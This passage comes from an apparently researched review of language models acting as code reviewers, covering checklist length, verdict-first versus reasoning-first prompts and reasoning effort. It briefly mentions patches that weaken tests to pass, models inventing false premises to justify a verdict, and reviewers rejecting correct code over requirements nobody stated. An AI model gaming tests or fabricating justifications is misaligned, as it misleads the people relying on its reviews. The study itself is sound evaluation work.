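Their study is the most careful recent test of checklist length, but it did not involve code. Claude models graded three kinds of text: security reports on invented cloud systems, summaries of conversations, and answers and news summaries based on source documents. The last two kinds had human labels. The table gives the two error rates with no checklist and with generic checklists of increasing length. With a checklist, a text was rejected if it failed any item.

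| | Conversation summaries: false approvals | Conversation summaries: false rejections | Document-based texts: false approvals | Document-based texts: false rejections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No list | 24.0% | 8.9% | 11.9% | 19.4% |
| 3 items | 22.6% | 13.7% | 7.5% | 22.5% |
| 6 items | 19.2% | 20.5% | 3.8% | 44.4% |
| 10 items | 16.4% | 23.3% | 5.0% | 58.8% |

Three items were a reasonable compromise on the document-based texts. Going from three items to ten cut false approvals by only 2.5 points and raised false rejections by 36. One of the worst items prohibited any conclusion that the source didn't directly support. More than half of the answers that people had judged faithful failed it, because answering a question from several passages usually takes a little inference.

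When the model read the same ten items as a single paragraph and gave one overall verdict, it rejected 25% of the faithful texts instead of 59%. This is evidence against applying a fixed rule to the answers. With an overall verdict, the model can ignore trivial failures, but a code reviewer can also ignore a defect it has just described.

The content of the items mattered more than their number. On the security reports, six items written by a person caught every flawed report and passed 95.8% of the correct ones. Twelve items that Claude Opus 5.5 wrote from the description of each system also caught every flawed report, but passed only 4.2% of the correct ones. Nearly all the items that failed correct reports required something outside the task, such as advice on fixing the problem. A model writing a checklist for code might similarly require the refund function to handle policies of zero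 length.

Asking a model to improve the checklist made it worse. Asgari and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5 review the human-written items for gaps and ambiguity over four rounds, and the share of correct reports that passed fell from 97.2% to 5.6% in one trial and 11.1% in the other. The share did not fall when Opus could only delete or merge items. Showing Opus the correct verdicts on 36 reports, which the researchers knew because they had planted the flaws, helped much more. When Opus used those verdicts to revise a list it had written itself, the pass rate for correct reports rose from 5.6% to over 80%, and the list still caught every flawed report.

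Another way to reduce false rejections is to tolerate one failed item. On the unrevised list, this raised the pass rate for correct reports from 5.6% to 69.4%. But the reviewer then approves every wrong program that fails only one item. On the revised list, 24 of the 72 flawed reports failed exactly one item and would have passed. The version of the refund function that divides by 365 would probably pass as well, since it fails only on the length of the year.

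It is usually better to remove bad items. Asgari and colleagues give a simple way to find them, based on the Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing credit among members of a group:

1. For each wrong program that the list rejects, divide one point of credit equally among the items that failed it.
2. For each correct program that the list rejects, divide one point of blame in the same way.
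3. For each item, count the wrong programs that no other item caught.

An item with blame and no catches of its own is a good candidate for deletion. The team has to recalculate after each deletion, because two items that catch the same bug may each look unnecessary until one is deleted. It should also keep an item about a serious past defect that is missing from the test set, since that item will have no credit however useful it is.

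### Defects that no question covers

The researchers also used the security reports to test for problems outside the checklist. They added a real weakness, unknown to the checklist's author, to the inventory of each of the 12 invented systems. Previously correct reports did not mention the new weakness, so they should now have failed. The human-written list caught none of the 12 omissions. Opus's revised list, which had an extra question on whether the report mentions "every other real weakness in the inventory", caught all 12. None of the items Opus added, including this one, failed a correct report.

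That question worked because the grader had an inventory of each system to compare with the report. A code reviewer has no inventory of possible bugs, so asking whether there are any other defects is close to asking for an ordinary review.

None of this shows that the list made the model worse at finding unlisted flaws, since the model did not grade those 12 reports without a list. The nearest evidence from code is that CriticGPT learned to ignore kinds of error that were rare in its training data, but training changes a model more deeply than a list in its prompt does. There is also some evidence that longer lists do not distract models. Asgari and colleagues found that putting the same item in a shorter or longer list, of up to 12 items, changed 2.1% to 3.5% of the answers for that item, while simply repeating a review changed up to 3.2%.

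A team can test whether a checklist narrows the reviewer's attention by dividing the subtle bugs in its test set into those that a checklist question covers and those that no question covers. If the checklist reviewer catches fewer of the uncovered bugs than the plain reviewer, the checklist is narrowing its attention. Keeping a separate plain review would then catch some of the missed bugs, but it would also cause more false rejections.

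### Experiments with human reviewers

Researchers were comparing checklists with other ways of reviewing software long before language models existed. Much of this work concerns inspections, in which several reviewers separately search a document for faults and then meet to collect them. Reviewers rely on experience in unguided reading, while in scenario-based reading each follows a procedure for finding a particular kind of fault.

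Porter, Votta and Basili (1998), in *Comparing Detection Methods for Software Requirements Inspections*, an experiment that dates from 1995, found no significant difference between checklist and unguided readers in the number of faults detected. Porter and Votta repeated the work with professionals in a paper of the same title. Scenario readers found a higher share of the faults than checklist or unguided readers, according to the summary in *An Empirical Comparative Study of Checklist based and Ad Hoc Code Reading* (2009). In the 2009 study, where people read code, unguided readers found about 43% of the defects and checklist readers about 35%. The checklist group also made slightly more false reports, but none of these differences was statistically significant.

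Other results are more favorable to checklists. The survey *A Roadmap on Modern Code Review* (2024) concludes that they help with complex reviews but may reduce performance on simpler ones.

The most useful experiment for anyone designing a checklist reviewer is by Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues (2022), in *Less is More*. They gave 150 participants, most of them working software engineers, a 160-line Java change with two security faults. One wrote users' passwords to an error log, and the other protected passwords with MD5, an outdated method that attackers can break. Participants worked under one of four sets of instructions:

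| Instructions | Found the password in the log | Found the use of MD5 |
|---|---|---|
| Review the code | 1 of 33 (3%) | 7 of 33 (21%) |
| Focus on security | 19 of 41 (46%) | 25 of 41 (61%) |
| Focus on security, with a 22-item checklist | 16 of 35 (46%) | 20 of 35 (57%) |
| Focus on security, with a 7-item checklist for this change | 19 of 41 (46%) | 28 of 41 (68%) |

Telling people to look for security problems raised the detection rate for the two faults combined from 12% to 54%, a factor of about four and a half. The paper describes participants with security instructions as eight times more likely to find a fault, but that figure compares odds rather than detection rates. The checklists added no significant benefit, although both contained items pointing to the two faults.

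People get tired and skip items, while a model can answer all 22 every time, so these results may not carry over to models. But they suggest comparing a checklist with a one-sentence instruction, such as "look for errors in date and money calculations", as well as with a plain reviewer. Without that comparison, a team cannot tell whether the sentence would have helped as much as the checklist.

### Checklists for real patches

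*Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents* (Raghavendra, Gunjal and colleagues, 2026) tested model-written checklists on code. For each issue in SWE-bench Verified, Claude Sonnet 4.5 explored the repository and wrote a list of yes-or-no items with weights from 1 to 3. The items covered whether a patch does what the issue requires, changes no more than it should, avoids cheating (by weakening tests, for example) and is likely to run properly. GPT-5 then answered the items for each patch without running any code. A patch's score was the weight of the items it passed divided by the total weight of the list.

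The researchers used these scores to choose the best of 16 patches that a smaller model, Qwen3-Coder, had written for each issue. Choosing at random solved 39.6% of the issues. Choosing the patch that GPT-5, without a checklist, rated most likely to be correct solved 50.2%, and choosing by checklist score solved 54.2%. Choosing a correct patch whenever there was one would have solved 65.6%.

Without a checklist, GPT-5 saw only the issue and the patch, so part of the gain may come from what Sonnet learned in the repository. That probably doesn't explain all of it, because Sonnet also explored the repository when it wrote tests or a model solution instead of a checklist. Choosing patches by the tests solved only 49.0%, and choosing by the model solution solved only 49.6%.

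The best of 16 patches may still be wrong, so choosing it is a different task from deciding whether one patch is good enough. The benchmark also counted issues as solved based on its own tests, which accept many plausible but wrong patches. In one analysis, Raghavendra and colleagues accepted patches that scored at least 0.7. On a checklist of 20 equally weighted items, a patch that fails one item scores 0.95, so a rule like this would approve most patches with a single subtle bug.

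For patches that passed the tests but scored below 0.7, GPT-5 labeled 54% of the failed items useful, most often because the patch had missed the root cause or an edge case. It labeled the other 46% redundant, too specific or in conflict with the issue. No person checked these labels in the main analysis, but they fit the pattern in the security reports, where model-written items often required more than the task did.

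A checklist based on a project's own rules can also make a reviewer's comments more useful to developers. *SGCR* (2025) describes such a reviewer in a company's live development process, where developers adopted 42% of its suggestions. That rate is 90.9% higher than an ordinary model reviewer's, which implies a rate of about 22% for the ordinary reviewer. A reviewer whose suggestions are often adopted can still approve many faulty changes.

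## Asking for step-by-step reasoning before the verdict

A checklist tells a reviewer what to look for. A chain-of-thought prompt tells it to work through the code in writing before it decides. People use the name loosely, though, and three different prompts are easy to confuse:

| Prompt | What the reviewer writes, in order |
|---|---|
| Reason, then decide | Analysis, verdict |
| Decide, then explain | Verdict, explanation |
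| Decide, explain and repair | Verdict, explanation, corrected code |

A model's reasoning can affect its verdict only if the prompt asks for the reasoning first. The finished reviews can look much alike in either order, since each contains a verdict and some reasoning.

### Why the order matters

A language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token can depend only on the text before it. If a review opens with "approve", nothing the model writes afterwards can have influenced that verdict, even if the model notices the leap-year bug two sentences later.

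In Jin and Chen's experiment, the models gave a verdict before explaining it, and some explanations contradicted the verdict. GPT-4o checked the reviews for these contradictions and found 147 in those by Gemini 2.0 Flash. In 88% of them, Gemini approved the code and then described a defect. GPT-4o found 61 contradictions in its own reviews, and in 93% of them it had rejected the code and then explained why the code was right.

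A model reads the whole prompt before it writes anything, so asking for an explanation or a repair can change the verdict, even though an explanation written after the verdict cannot.

Putting the reasoning first lets it inform the verdict but does not guarantee that it will. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) reports that a model's final answer could be predicted from its internal activity before it had written any reasoning. Altering that activity to push the model toward a wrong answer sometimes led it to invent false premises to support the answer, or to draw a conclusion that did not follow. A code reviewer might likewise form an impression of a patch and then write an analysis to match.

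One possible safeguard is to adapt a summary-ranking method from *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026). In that method, the model first collects notes with quotations from the source and cannot edit them later. It then scores each summary from those notes alone. A code reviewer could do the same with worked examples, so that the final step uses the calculations but no early opinion about the patch.

Putting the visible reasoning before the verdict probably matters less for models with built-in reasoning, because they work through a problem before they begin their answer. These models judged code better than other models in *CodeJudgeBench* (2025).

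### Two reviews of the refund function

A reason-first prompt for the refund function might read:

> List what the requirement asks for. Choose inputs that could break the code. For each input, work out the correct result from the requirement, then work out what the code returns. Do not rewrite the code. Give your verdict last.

Suppose the reviewer receives the version that always divides by 365. A good review, invented here, would go like this:

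> The requirement is to use the actual length of the policy year, which is 366 days for a policy covering 2028. If the premium is $732 and the customer cancels on 1 July, 184 days are left, so the refund should be 732 × 184 / 366 = $368.00. The code returns 732 × 184 / 365 = $369.01, so I reject it.

The reasoning helps because it produces two numbers that the reviewer can compare. Another reviewer could follow the same prompt and write:

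> The refund must be proportional to the days left. The code subtracts calendar dates, so it counts 29 February correctly. If a customer cancels a $730 policy for 2027 on 1 July, 184 days are left and the code returns 730 × 184 / 365 = $368.00, which is right. It returns the full $730 on the first day and $2.00 on the last. I approve the change.

This review tests more inputs, and every calculation is correct. But the remark about 29 February is true only for the days left, and the reviewer never tries a policy that includes that date. A reader might well trust this review more than the shorter one that found the bug.

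A reviewer can also choose the right input and still miss the fault. It might pick the 2028 policy but write 366 where the code has 365, because it describes the code it expects. If the reviewer can run code, running the function on the chosen input prevents this mistake, but it doesn't help the reviewer choose the input.

### When the reviewer must explain and repair

Jin and Chen compared the two verdict-first prompts with a plain request for a verdict. They took over 700 Python tasks from MBPP, a similar collection called HumanEval, and QuixBugs, a small set of algorithms with known bugs. Each task came with a correct version and a buggy one, which made over 1,400 programs. Five models judged the programs under three prompts:

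- The plain prompt asked whether the code met the requirement, and allowed only "yes" or "no".
- The explanation prompt asked for the same answer, followed by a short reason.
- The repair prompt asked for the answer and, if it was "no", for an explanation and corrected code.

Each cell in the table gives the false approval rate on HumanEval, followed by the false rejection rate.

| Model | Plain | Explanation | Repair |
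|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2.4% / 26.2% | 0% / 58.5% | 0% / 73.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2.4% / 26.2% | 1.2% / 34.1% | 0.6% / 36.0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 8.5% / 25.6% | 7.3% / 23.2% | 5.5% / 34.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 17.1% / 57.3% | 6.7% / 86.6% | 6.1% / 84.1% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 6.7% / 35.9% | 14.6% / 31.1% | 4.9% / 48.8% |

GPT-4o changed the most. The repair prompt reduced the number of buggy functions it approved from 4 out of 164 to 0, but increased the number of correct functions it rejected from 43 to 120. If 20% of incoming changes were wrong and these rates held, the repair prompt would prevent about 5 false approvals and add 376 false rejections per 1,000 changes.

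Claude Sonnet 4.5 shifted in the same direction, but by less. Its false approvals fell from 2.4% to 0.6% and its false rejections rose from 26.2% to 36.0%. The size of the shift is uncertain because Claude's false rejection rate with the repair prompt was 46.0% in a later experiment in the same paper, on the same benchmark, which would make the increase about twice as large.

Mistral Small is the clearest exception. It became more lenient when asked to explain its verdict: its false approvals more than doubled, from 6.7% to 14.6%, and its false rejections fell slightly. The repair prompt made it stricter than it was with the plain prompt.

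Jin and Chen conclude that more elaborate prompts tend to make models reject more code. The repair prompt fits that conclusion very well, since it raised the false rejection rate above the plain prompt's in all 15 combinations of model and benchmark. The explanation prompt fits much less well. Asking only for an explanation raised the rate in eight combinations, lowered it in six and left it unchanged in one.

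The difference may arise because asking for corrected code implies that the code contains an error. Jin and Chen acknowledge that a prompt may change the standard a model applies rather than how well it reasons. They tested only one wording of each prompt, so the effect might also come from a detail of the wording.

A more basic limit of the study is that all three prompts asked for the verdict first. The paper discusses its results as evidence about step-by-step prompting, but it measured the effect of having to explain and repair after the verdict. The results are a good reason not to ask for a fix along with the verdict, but they don't show whether reasoning before the verdict helps.

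### The reasons models gave for rejecting correct code

Invented requirements were only one of the complaints that Jin and Chen found when they classified the false rejections. Four complaints account for 87.2% of the total:

| Complaint about correct code | Share |
|---|---|
| The logic is wrong or a step is missing | 48.2% |
| The code breaks a requirement that nobody stated | 14.1% |
| A boundary is wrong, such as "less than" where "at most" belongs | 13.2% |
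| The code breaks a requirement that the model misread | 11.7% |

Complaints about style, speed or numerical precision were rare, so telling the reviewer to ignore style would not have helped much. Every model's most common complaint was faulty logic, often without an input that would show the fault. Requiring the reviewer to give such an input, as the sample checklist item does, would let a team check the claim. The team can also run the model's proposed fix against tests, as Jin and Chen's filter does.

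These explanations may not be the real reasons the models rejected the code. Each came after the verdict, so a model that had already answered "no" had to name a fault, and "the logic is wrong" is an easy one to write.

Even when a model correctly rejected a buggy program, its diagnosis was often doubtful. GPT-4o compared the explanations with the known bugs and found that they described the symptom correctly in 91% to 100% of cases, depending on the model and benchmark, but matched the category of the underlying bug in only 38% to 75%. In one example, a function that counts digits stops its loop at 12 instead of 0. The model's explanation was that part of the counting logic was missing, while the bug was labeled as a wrong value. This difference seems forgivable, so the match rates may understate how well the models diagnosed bugs. Symptoms such as "incorrect output" are easy to match because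 they fit nearly any bug.

### Designs that analyze first

*CodeJudge* (Tong and Zhang, 2024) describes an early reviewer that reasons before giving a verdict. The model first lists what the task requires, examines the code's logic and reports any requirement the code does not meet. It then reads its report and decides whether the code is correct.

Asking for step-by-step reasoning first raised GPT-3.5's accuracy as a reviewer from 65.2% to 73.1% on HumanEval exercises in five programming languages, with no correct solution to compare with. On harder competition problems, accuracy rose from 40.3% to 57.0%. Llama 3 70B, a stronger model, gained less on the HumanEval exercises, between 2.5 and 6.3 percentage points depending on the language. These models are now old. Accuracy also counts missed bugs and rejections of correct code together, so these figures don't show whether the reviewer caught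 more bugs or only rejected correct code less often.

In a separate comparison on the same exercises, a generic chain-of-thought prompt reached 68.6% accuracy, against 74.4% for CodeJudge. Adding the prompt to CodeJudge lowered its accuracy to 72.2%. Tong and Zhang give two examples of how the prompt went wrong.

In one case, the task was to find the largest number in a list that appears at least as many times as its own value. The code was correct. The prompt asked for reasoning first, but the model gave its verdict in the first sentence, saying that the code did not cover all the required functions. It then defended that verdict by claiming that the code ignored how often each number appears, although most of the code counts those appearances.

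In the other case, the function was empty. The reviewer pointed this out, wrote a complete version, and then judged that version instead of the original, concluding that "this code snippet covers the required functionalities". Asking for a fix could cause a false approval in this way, so the sample prompt for the refund function says not to rewrite the code.

Separating the steps did not remove such mistakes. Tong and Zhang examined 600 wrong judgments by CodeJudge. The model had misinterpreted what the code did in 53% of them, misidentified the requirements in 26%, and required error handling that the task did not need in 21%.

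*Uncovering Systematic Failures of LLMs in Verifying Code Against Natural Language Specifications* (Jin and Chen, 2025), which predates the same authors' five-model experiment, tested two prompts that ask for analysis before the verdict. With one, the model lists the obligations in the requirement, marks each as satisfied or not, and then decides. With the other, it describes what the program should do and what the code actually does, then compares the two. On HumanEval, GPT-4o rejected 89.0% of correct functions with a repair prompt, 47.6% with a plain prompt, 28.0% with the list of obligations and 14.6% with the comparison.

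Across three models and three benchmarks, the two analysis-first prompts reduced false rejections in 14 of 18 comparisons. So a longer prompt does not always make a reviewer stricter, and its instructions seem to matter more than its length. But every program in this study was correct, so the new prompts may only have made the models more lenient.

*Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) had LLM judges compare answers to general questions, with and without writing an explanation before the verdict. Without the explanation, their judgments generally became less consistent on easy comparisons. On hard ones, the weaker models often became much less consistent, while a few of the strongest stayed stable or improved slightly. This is only indirect evidence about catching bugs, because a judge can be consistent and still wrong.

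The most direct comparison of prompts is by Crupi, Tufano and colleagues (2025), in *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization*. Eight models judged 1,405 Java and 1,281 Python functions, some by people and most by models, using four prompts:

- a rating followed by a rationale
- a rating alone
- automated chain-of-thought, which asks the model to think step by step and then, in a second request, to answer yes or no
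- "slow thinking", a version of the CodeJudge prompt

The researchers compared the verdicts with test results using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two sets of verdicts agree only as often as chance would predict and 1 when they agree completely. The table shows three of the larger models, with Java first and Python second.

| Prompt | GPT-4 Turbo | GPT-3.5 Turbo | CodeLlama 34B |
|---|---|---|---|
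| Rating and rationale | 0.17 / 0.07 | 0.10 / 0.05 | 0.16 / 0.04 |
| Rating alone | 0.16 / 0.05 | 0.07 / 0.03 | 0.21 / 0.03 |
| Automated chain-of-thought | 0.21 / 0.10 | 0.16 / 0.09 | 0.10 / 0.03 |
| Slow thinking | 0.15 / 0.11 | 0.07 / 0.06 | 0.06 / 0.06 |

Automated chain-of-thought helped both GPT models a little in both languages, but on Java it halved CodeLlama's agreement with the tests. The CodeJudge prompt had helped GPT-3.5 on short exercises, but on Java it was no better than asking GPT-3.5 for a rating alone. Crupi and colleagues call the differences between prompts "rather minor", which seems fair, since even the best result in the table is close to chance.

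Many of these functions depend on code that the reviewer could not see, but repeating the analysis on self-contained functions led to the same conclusions, so the missing code does not explain the poor results. Ambiguous requirements probably explain some of the poor results. In a sample of false approvals that the researchers read by hand, 27% involved an unclear description, and in 37% the model had missed faulty behavior.

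### Better judgment or a stricter reviewer

Like a checklist, a new prompt can make a reviewer better at telling wrong code from correct code, or it can only make the reviewer stricter. To tell which happened, a team has to compare both how often the reviewer accepts wrong code and how often it rejects correct code.

In a further test, Crupi and colleagues took functions that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 Turbo had correctly approved and made two altered copies of each, one with a bug and one with a harmless change such as a renamed variable. GPT-3.5 rejected at least 88% of the buggy copies, but it also rejected 46% of the harmless Java copies and 54% of the harmless Python ones, so its rejection rate on buggy code is misleading on its own.

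If a new prompt lowers both error rates by more than luck would explain, discrimination has improved. Gemini's results with the explanation prompt on HumanEval look like this, but the gain was only 2 fewer false approvals and 4 fewer false rejections among 328 programs. More often, one rate falls while the other rises. It then helps to ask what random strictness would have achieved. Suppose a team took the plain reviewer's approvals and rejected some of them by lot, until the false rejection rate matched that of the new prompt. The false approval rate would fall to

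*a* × (1 − *r*₂) / (1 − *r*₁)

where *a* is the plain reviewer's false approval rate, *r*₁ is its false rejection rate and *r*₂ is the false rejection rate with the new prompt. Random rejection removes the same share of wrong and correct approvals, so a prompt that improves discrimination has to do better than this.

For GPT-4o with the repair prompt on HumanEval, the formula gives 2.4% × 26.8 / 73.8, or 0.9%. The measured rate was lower, at 0%, but this is weak evidence that GPT-4o's judgment improved. The plain reviewer had approved only four buggy functions, and random rejection would have removed all four about 16% of the time.

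The case is stronger on MBPP, where GPT-4o approved 19 buggy functions with the plain prompt. With the explanation prompt, it rejected all 19, but it also rejected 74.1% of correct functions, up from 35.9%. The extra rejections did fall more heavily on buggy code. If they had been random, GPT-4o would still have approved about 8 of the 19 buggy functions, and the chance of it rejecting all 19 would have been less than 1 in 10,000.

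Claude's result differs between the paper's two sets of figures. In the main experiment, the repair prompt gave a false approval rate of 0.6% on HumanEval, where random rejection would give 2.1%. In the later experiment, the rate was 1.9%, and random rejection would give 1.8%.

Doing better than random rejection is still easy. Even a plain reviewer told to reject code whenever it has doubts would probably manage it, since it should doubt wrong code more often than correct code. A team should therefore include that reviewer in the comparison. If its two error rates match those of the reviewer that reasons step by step, the reasoning has only made the reviewer stricter.

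On the present evidence, asking for a repair mostly makes reviewers stricter, and they reject much more correct code as a result. Analysis before the verdict looks more promising, but the supporting evidence comes from old models, and the comparison by Crupi and colleagues found little benefit. None of these experiments moved the verdict from the beginning of a prompt to the end while keeping the rest of the wording the same and reporting both error rates. A team with a paired test set can do this with fairly little effort by running four reviewers on the same programs: a plain one, a plain one told to reject when in doubt, one that explains after its verdict, and one that gives the same explanation before it. If reasoning before the verdict helps, the last reviewer should approve fewer wrong programs than the third without rejecting more correct ones.

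## Choosing how much reasoning effort to pay for

Users of a reasoning model do not have to ask for step-by-step work. They choose the reasoning effort, usually from a short list such as low, medium and high. Providers charge for the reasoning as well as for the model's other input and output, so a higher setting usually costs more.

If a reviewer has tools, effort affects how many files it opens, how many commands it runs and whether it tests the code, as well as how long it thinks. A reviewer at low effort might read the refund function that always divides by 365 and approve it, while at high effort it might run the function on several policies and find one that gets the wrong refund.

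### Three models at three settings

Shen and colleagues ran the most detailed test of how reasoning effort affects code review. Claude Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 (from most to least expensive) each reviewed the same 90 agent-written Django patches at low, medium and high effort, for a total of 810 reviews. By the corrected labels, 55 of the patches were wrong and 35 were correct.

| Model and effort | Wrong patches approved (of 55) | Correct patches rejected (of 35) | Mean cost per review | Median tool calls |
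|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus, low | 37 (67%) | 2 (6%) | $0.044 | 3 |
| Opus, medium | 26 (47%) | 2 (6%) | $0.095 | 4 |
| Opus, high | 25 (45%) | 2 (6%) | $0.120 | 4 |
| Sonnet, low | 36 (65%) | 2 (6%) | $0.023 | 2.5 |
| Sonnet, medium | 33 (60%) | 3 (9%) | $0.027 | 2 |
| Sonnet, high | 27 (49%) | 3 (9%) | $0.047 | 4 |
| Haiku, low | 43 (78%) | 2 (6%) | $0.002 | 3 |
| Haiku, medium | 35 (64%) | 7 (20%) | $0.004 | 4 |
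| Haiku, high | 28 (51%) | 4 (11%) | $0.008 | 7.5 |

All three models approved fewer wrong patches at high effort than at low, and rejected at most two more correct ones. Opus made nearly all of its improvement by medium effort. Haiku was stricter at medium effort than at low, rejecting about another one in seven of the wrong patches and about the same share of the correct ones. It became better at telling them apart only at high effort.

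The few false rejections at low effort are weak evidence of good reviewing, because a reviewer that approves patches without checking them never rejects a correct one. Opus did no thinking in 18 of its 90 low-effort reviews and approved all 18 patches, 6 of which were wrong. Opus also ran no tests in 23 of its low-effort reviews, and Sonnet ran none in 34.

Most of the extra rejections at high effort seem to have been for good reasons. Between low and high effort, the number of rejections that named the defect behind the "wrong" label rose from 12 to 22 for Opus, from 13 to 22 for Sonnet and from 9 to 17 for Haiku. Language models made these classifications too, and no person checked them.

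### What the researchers predicted in advance

Shen and colleagues preregistered the Opus part of the study, which means they publicly filed their hypotheses and methods before the main reviews began. This prevents researchers from choosing hypotheses that fit the results. They made three predictions:

- Opus approves fewer wrong patches at high effort than at low. The results supported this.
- At medium effort, Opus approves at most 15 percentage points more of the wrong patches than at high effort. The results supported this too. The difference was 1.8 points, with a 95% interval from −6.5 to 10.8.
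- A review at medium effort costs at least 30% less than one at high effort. This was wrong, since the typical saving was only 20%.

The 15-point margin is generous. The interval still allows medium effort to miss about one more wrong patch in ten than high effort does.

The results for Sonnet and Haiku are exploratory because the researchers never filed their written plan for these models, and after collecting the data they replaced its hypotheses with the ones for Opus. Haiku clearly did better at high effort than at low, catching 16 wrong patches that it had approved at low effort and missing 1 that it had caught. For Sonnet the counts were 12 and 3, which narrowly missed the stricter threshold used to account for testing several hypotheses. Medium effort cost 39% less than high for Sonnet and 51% less for Haiku, but the data did not show that either model's accuracy at medium was within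 15 points of its accuracy at high.

The preregistered plan also used the original labels. With those labels, the results support the same two predictions about Opus, but high effort looks no better than medium. Opus approved 33 of 60 wrong patches at both settings. It rejected 4 of 30 correct patches at medium effort and 5 at high.

### The cost of one more catch

Shen and colleagues calculated the cost of each extra catch by dividing the extra cost of all 90 reviews by the number of extra wrong patches caught. But 61% of their patches were wrong, far more than most teams would see. The last column of the table shows the cost if 16.7% of patches were wrong, which is the share of passing Django patches that stronger tests reject.

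| Change in effort | Extra wrong patches caught | Change in false rejections | Cost per extra catch in the study | Cost if 16.7% of patches are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus, low to medium | 11 | 0 | $0.41 | $1.51 |
| Opus, medium to high | 1 | 0 | $2.30 | $8.43 |
| Sonnet, low to medium | 3 | +1 | $0.12 | $0.44 |
| Sonnet, medium to high | 6 | 0 | $0.30 | $1.08 |
| Haiku, low to medium | 8 | +5 | $0.02 | $0.06 |
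| Haiku, medium to high | 7 | −3 | $0.05 | $0.19 |

The figures for raising Opus from medium to high effort are very uncertain because they depend on a net difference of one patch. All the figures leave out the cost of the machines that ran the code and the time developers spend on mistaken rejections. Even so, most of these amounts are small compared with the cost of a bug that reaches users.

Low effort on an expensive model was a poor choice in this study. Opus at low effort cost over five times as much per review as Haiku at high effort but caught fewer wrong patches (18 versus 27). Opus at medium effort caught 29 and had half as many false rejections as Haiku at high effort, but cost about 12 times as much. The sample is too small to tell which of these two settings is more accurate.

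### Patches that may not be wrong

The biggest doubt about these results is that 32 of the "wrong" patches may not be wrong, because they failed a test of behavior the issue may not have required. Excluding them leaves 23 wrong patches, and the two predictions about accuracy no longer hold for any model. The table shows how many wrong patches each model approved, with and without the 32.

| Model | All 55, low effort | All 55, high effort | Remaining 23, low effort | Remaining 23, high effort |
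|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus | 67% | 45% | 57% | 35% |
| Sonnet | 65% | 49% | 52% | 39% |
| Haiku | 78% | 51% | 74% | 48% |

The improvements are nearly as large as before, and for Opus the drop is 22 points either way. The predictions fail mainly because 23 patches are too few to rule out luck.

A more serious problem is that rejecting a disputed patch may be a mistake. Opus rejected 8 of the 32 disputed patches at low effort and 15 at high effort. If all 32 are correct, its false rejection rate rose from 15% (10 of 67) to 25% (17 of 67) instead of staying at 6%. Added strictness would then explain part of the apparent improvement in detection, but not all of it, because random extra rejections would have left about 11 of the 23 remaining wrong patches approved, and Opus approved 8 at high effort.

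The truth probably lies somewhere in between, since Opus was the only judge of what each issue required.

### Remembering the official fix

Opus remembers many of the official fixes, and this seems to have made it worse at spotting patches that differ from them. Other runs of Opus read the 270 reviews and flagged 107 as relying on memory of the fix. The flagged reviews approved wrong patches 71% of the time (34 of 48), and the others 46% of the time (54 of 117).

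The test in which Opus wrote official fixes from the issue text alone gave a similar result. At medium effort, Opus approved 64% of the wrong patches for issues whose fix it had fully reproduced, and 27% for issues whose fix it had reproduced only in part. The gap was 25 or 26 points at the other two settings. Higher effort reduced false approvals in both groups. Perhaps Opus approves patches that resemble a memorized fix without checking the details, but the issues it has memorized may also be harder to review. A team's rates on private code could therefore be quite different.

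The study also covers only one project, programming language, prompt and model family. Each model reviewed each patch once per setting. Opus repeated 20 of its high-effort reviews and gave the same verdict every time, but with so few repeats, the true rate of changed verdicts could still be as high as about 16%.

Shen develops Trust My Bot, software that puts every change a coding agent makes through a review gate, and Zhang is also a member of the organization. They have an interest in showing that such gates work, though their conclusion that no setting is a strong gate does little to serve it. Claude Opus 5.5, one of the reviewers tested, computed the statistics and drafted the paper. The verdicts and analysis code are public, so others can check the calculations, but the full transcripts are not.

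### Effort in other reviewers

Trębacz and colleagues at OpenAI varied how many tokens GPT-5.1-Codex could use for a review and measured how many known problems it found in OpenAI's own code. Even with a small fraction of the tokens needed to write the code, the reviewer found a large share of the serious problems. When they cut the budget, its performance fell faster on code written by Codex than on code written by people, so a team that reviews mostly model-written code has more reason to pay for extra effort. The OpenAI post plots the results as curves and gives no figures in the text.

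An earlier review model found all the known problems in this experiment's test set, so the set excludes any that model missed, possibly including the subtle defects for which extra effort matters most. Trębacz and colleagues report that extra budget mostly reduced false alarms, whereas in the Django study it mostly reduced false approvals. They don't explain how they counted false alarms.

*(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) uses 1,000 changes from 98 open-source projects, each containing a bug that people later confirmed. A bug counted as found if the reviewer described it in one of its five most serious comments. Raising the reasoning effort increased the share of bugs found from 36% to 57%, but cost 23 times as much. Prompts that encouraged the reviewer to explore the code more improved detection by up to 5.8% and cost only 10% more, so a team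 should probably try such a prompt before paying for the highest effort. The benchmark included no correct changes, so it does not measure the false rejection rate.

The benefit of more reasoning effort also depends on the model. *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (2026) reports that when Gemini 3.1 Pro graded 200 proofs, using about four times as much reasoning quadrupled the cost but left agreement with the reference grades at 84%. Ten verdicts changed, but the changes canceled out. On another sample, agreement for GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, rose from 72% at minimal effort to 84% at very high effort. These tests used proofs rather than code, but both can contain subtle errors that are easy to miss.

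### Less improvement on hard examples

An earlier study, *CodeJudgeBench*, compared reasoning models with models that answer directly. It gave 26 judges 5,352 pairs of answers to programming tasks, each pair containing one right answer and one wrong one. The judges had to choose the right answer without running any code, so guessing would score 50%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which answers directly, averaged 59%, while the reasoning models Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 80% and 82%. Qwen3-8B, a small reasoning model, scored 66%, higher than a model trained specifically for judging that has about nine times as many parameters.

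The improvement was smaller on hard examples. In the code-writing tasks, Claude 4 Sonnet beat Claude 3.5 Sonnet by 26 points on easy pairs and 27 on medium ones, but by only 12 on hard ones, where it scored 56%. This suggests that reasoning helps less with subtle bugs, though the benchmark exaggerates the difference because it defines hard pairs as those that strong judges tended to get wrong. The reasoning models were also newer, so reasoning may not explain all of the improvement.

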